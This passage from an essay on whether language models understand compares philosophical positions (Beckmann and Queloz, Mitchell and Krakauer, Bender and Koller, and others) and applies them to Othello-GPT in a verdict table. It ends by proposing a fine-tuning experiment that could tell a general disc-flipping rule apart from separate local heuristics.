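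Human skill is mixed as well. Chess players rely on habits and rules of thumb, and nobody concludes that they don't understand chess. Beckmann and Queloz accept the comparison but point out that people can notice that a shortcut is failing, override it, and look for a few principles that explain many facts. They compare a language model to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. They conclude that such a system can have understanding but doesn't deserve the trust we give to a person who understands, because we can't tell from a good answer which members produced it. This seems right, and it makes the mixture a better argument against relying on a model than against crediting it with any understanding.

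Mitchell and Krakauer suggest there may be several kinds of understanding. The human kind needs little data and produces compact causal models, as when astronomers moved from Ptolemy's epicycles to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's gravity. Another kind might use an enormous number of correlations to predict things that people can't, as DeepMind's AlphaFold does for the shapes of proteins. Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether it would still make sense to call such correlations "spurious" if they worked as well as human understanding. The danger is that any success could count as a new kind of understanding. To avoid that, defenders of this view would have to say in advance which failures would show that a system lacks the kind in question.

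In a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Researchers still disagree. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reports evidence that models solve tasks once thought to require humanlike cognition, along with failures that show how their cognition differs from ours.

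### "The model understands Othello"

This sentence could mean that Othello-GPT understands which moves are legal, or that it understands the game, including how to win. The version trained on random moves could not have learned about winning, because the moves in its training games were not chosen to win. The verdicts below concern legal moves. Beckmann and Queloz discuss this network themselves, and the other verdicts come from applying each position's own standard to it.

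| Position | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The argument from internal models | yes, to a small degree | the encoded board drives its moves, but there is little evidence that it uses the board for anything else |
| Beckmann and Queloz | yes, as state-of-the-world understanding | it updates the board after every move; a single rule for flipping discs would be needed for principled understanding |
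| Mitchell and Krakauer | not in the human way, perhaps in another | it trained on 20 million games, while a person can learn the rules in minutes |
| Sceptics about heuristics | no | narrow rules produce much of its behaviour |
| Bender and Koller | no | it has only lists of moves, with no link to players or discs |
| Pafla and colleagues | probably not | it can't take part in a game, for example by objecting when an opponent cheats |

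Beckmann and Queloz and the sceptics about heuristics could both learn from a further experiment. Researchers could fine-tune the network on a version of Othello in which diagonal lines no longer count, using games that show the change in only one corner of the board. If the network has a general rule for flipping discs, it should apply the change everywhere, but if it has separate rules for each area, it should keep flipping diagonal lines in the other three corners. Neither result would change Bender and Koller's verdict, because the network would still have learned only from lists of moves.
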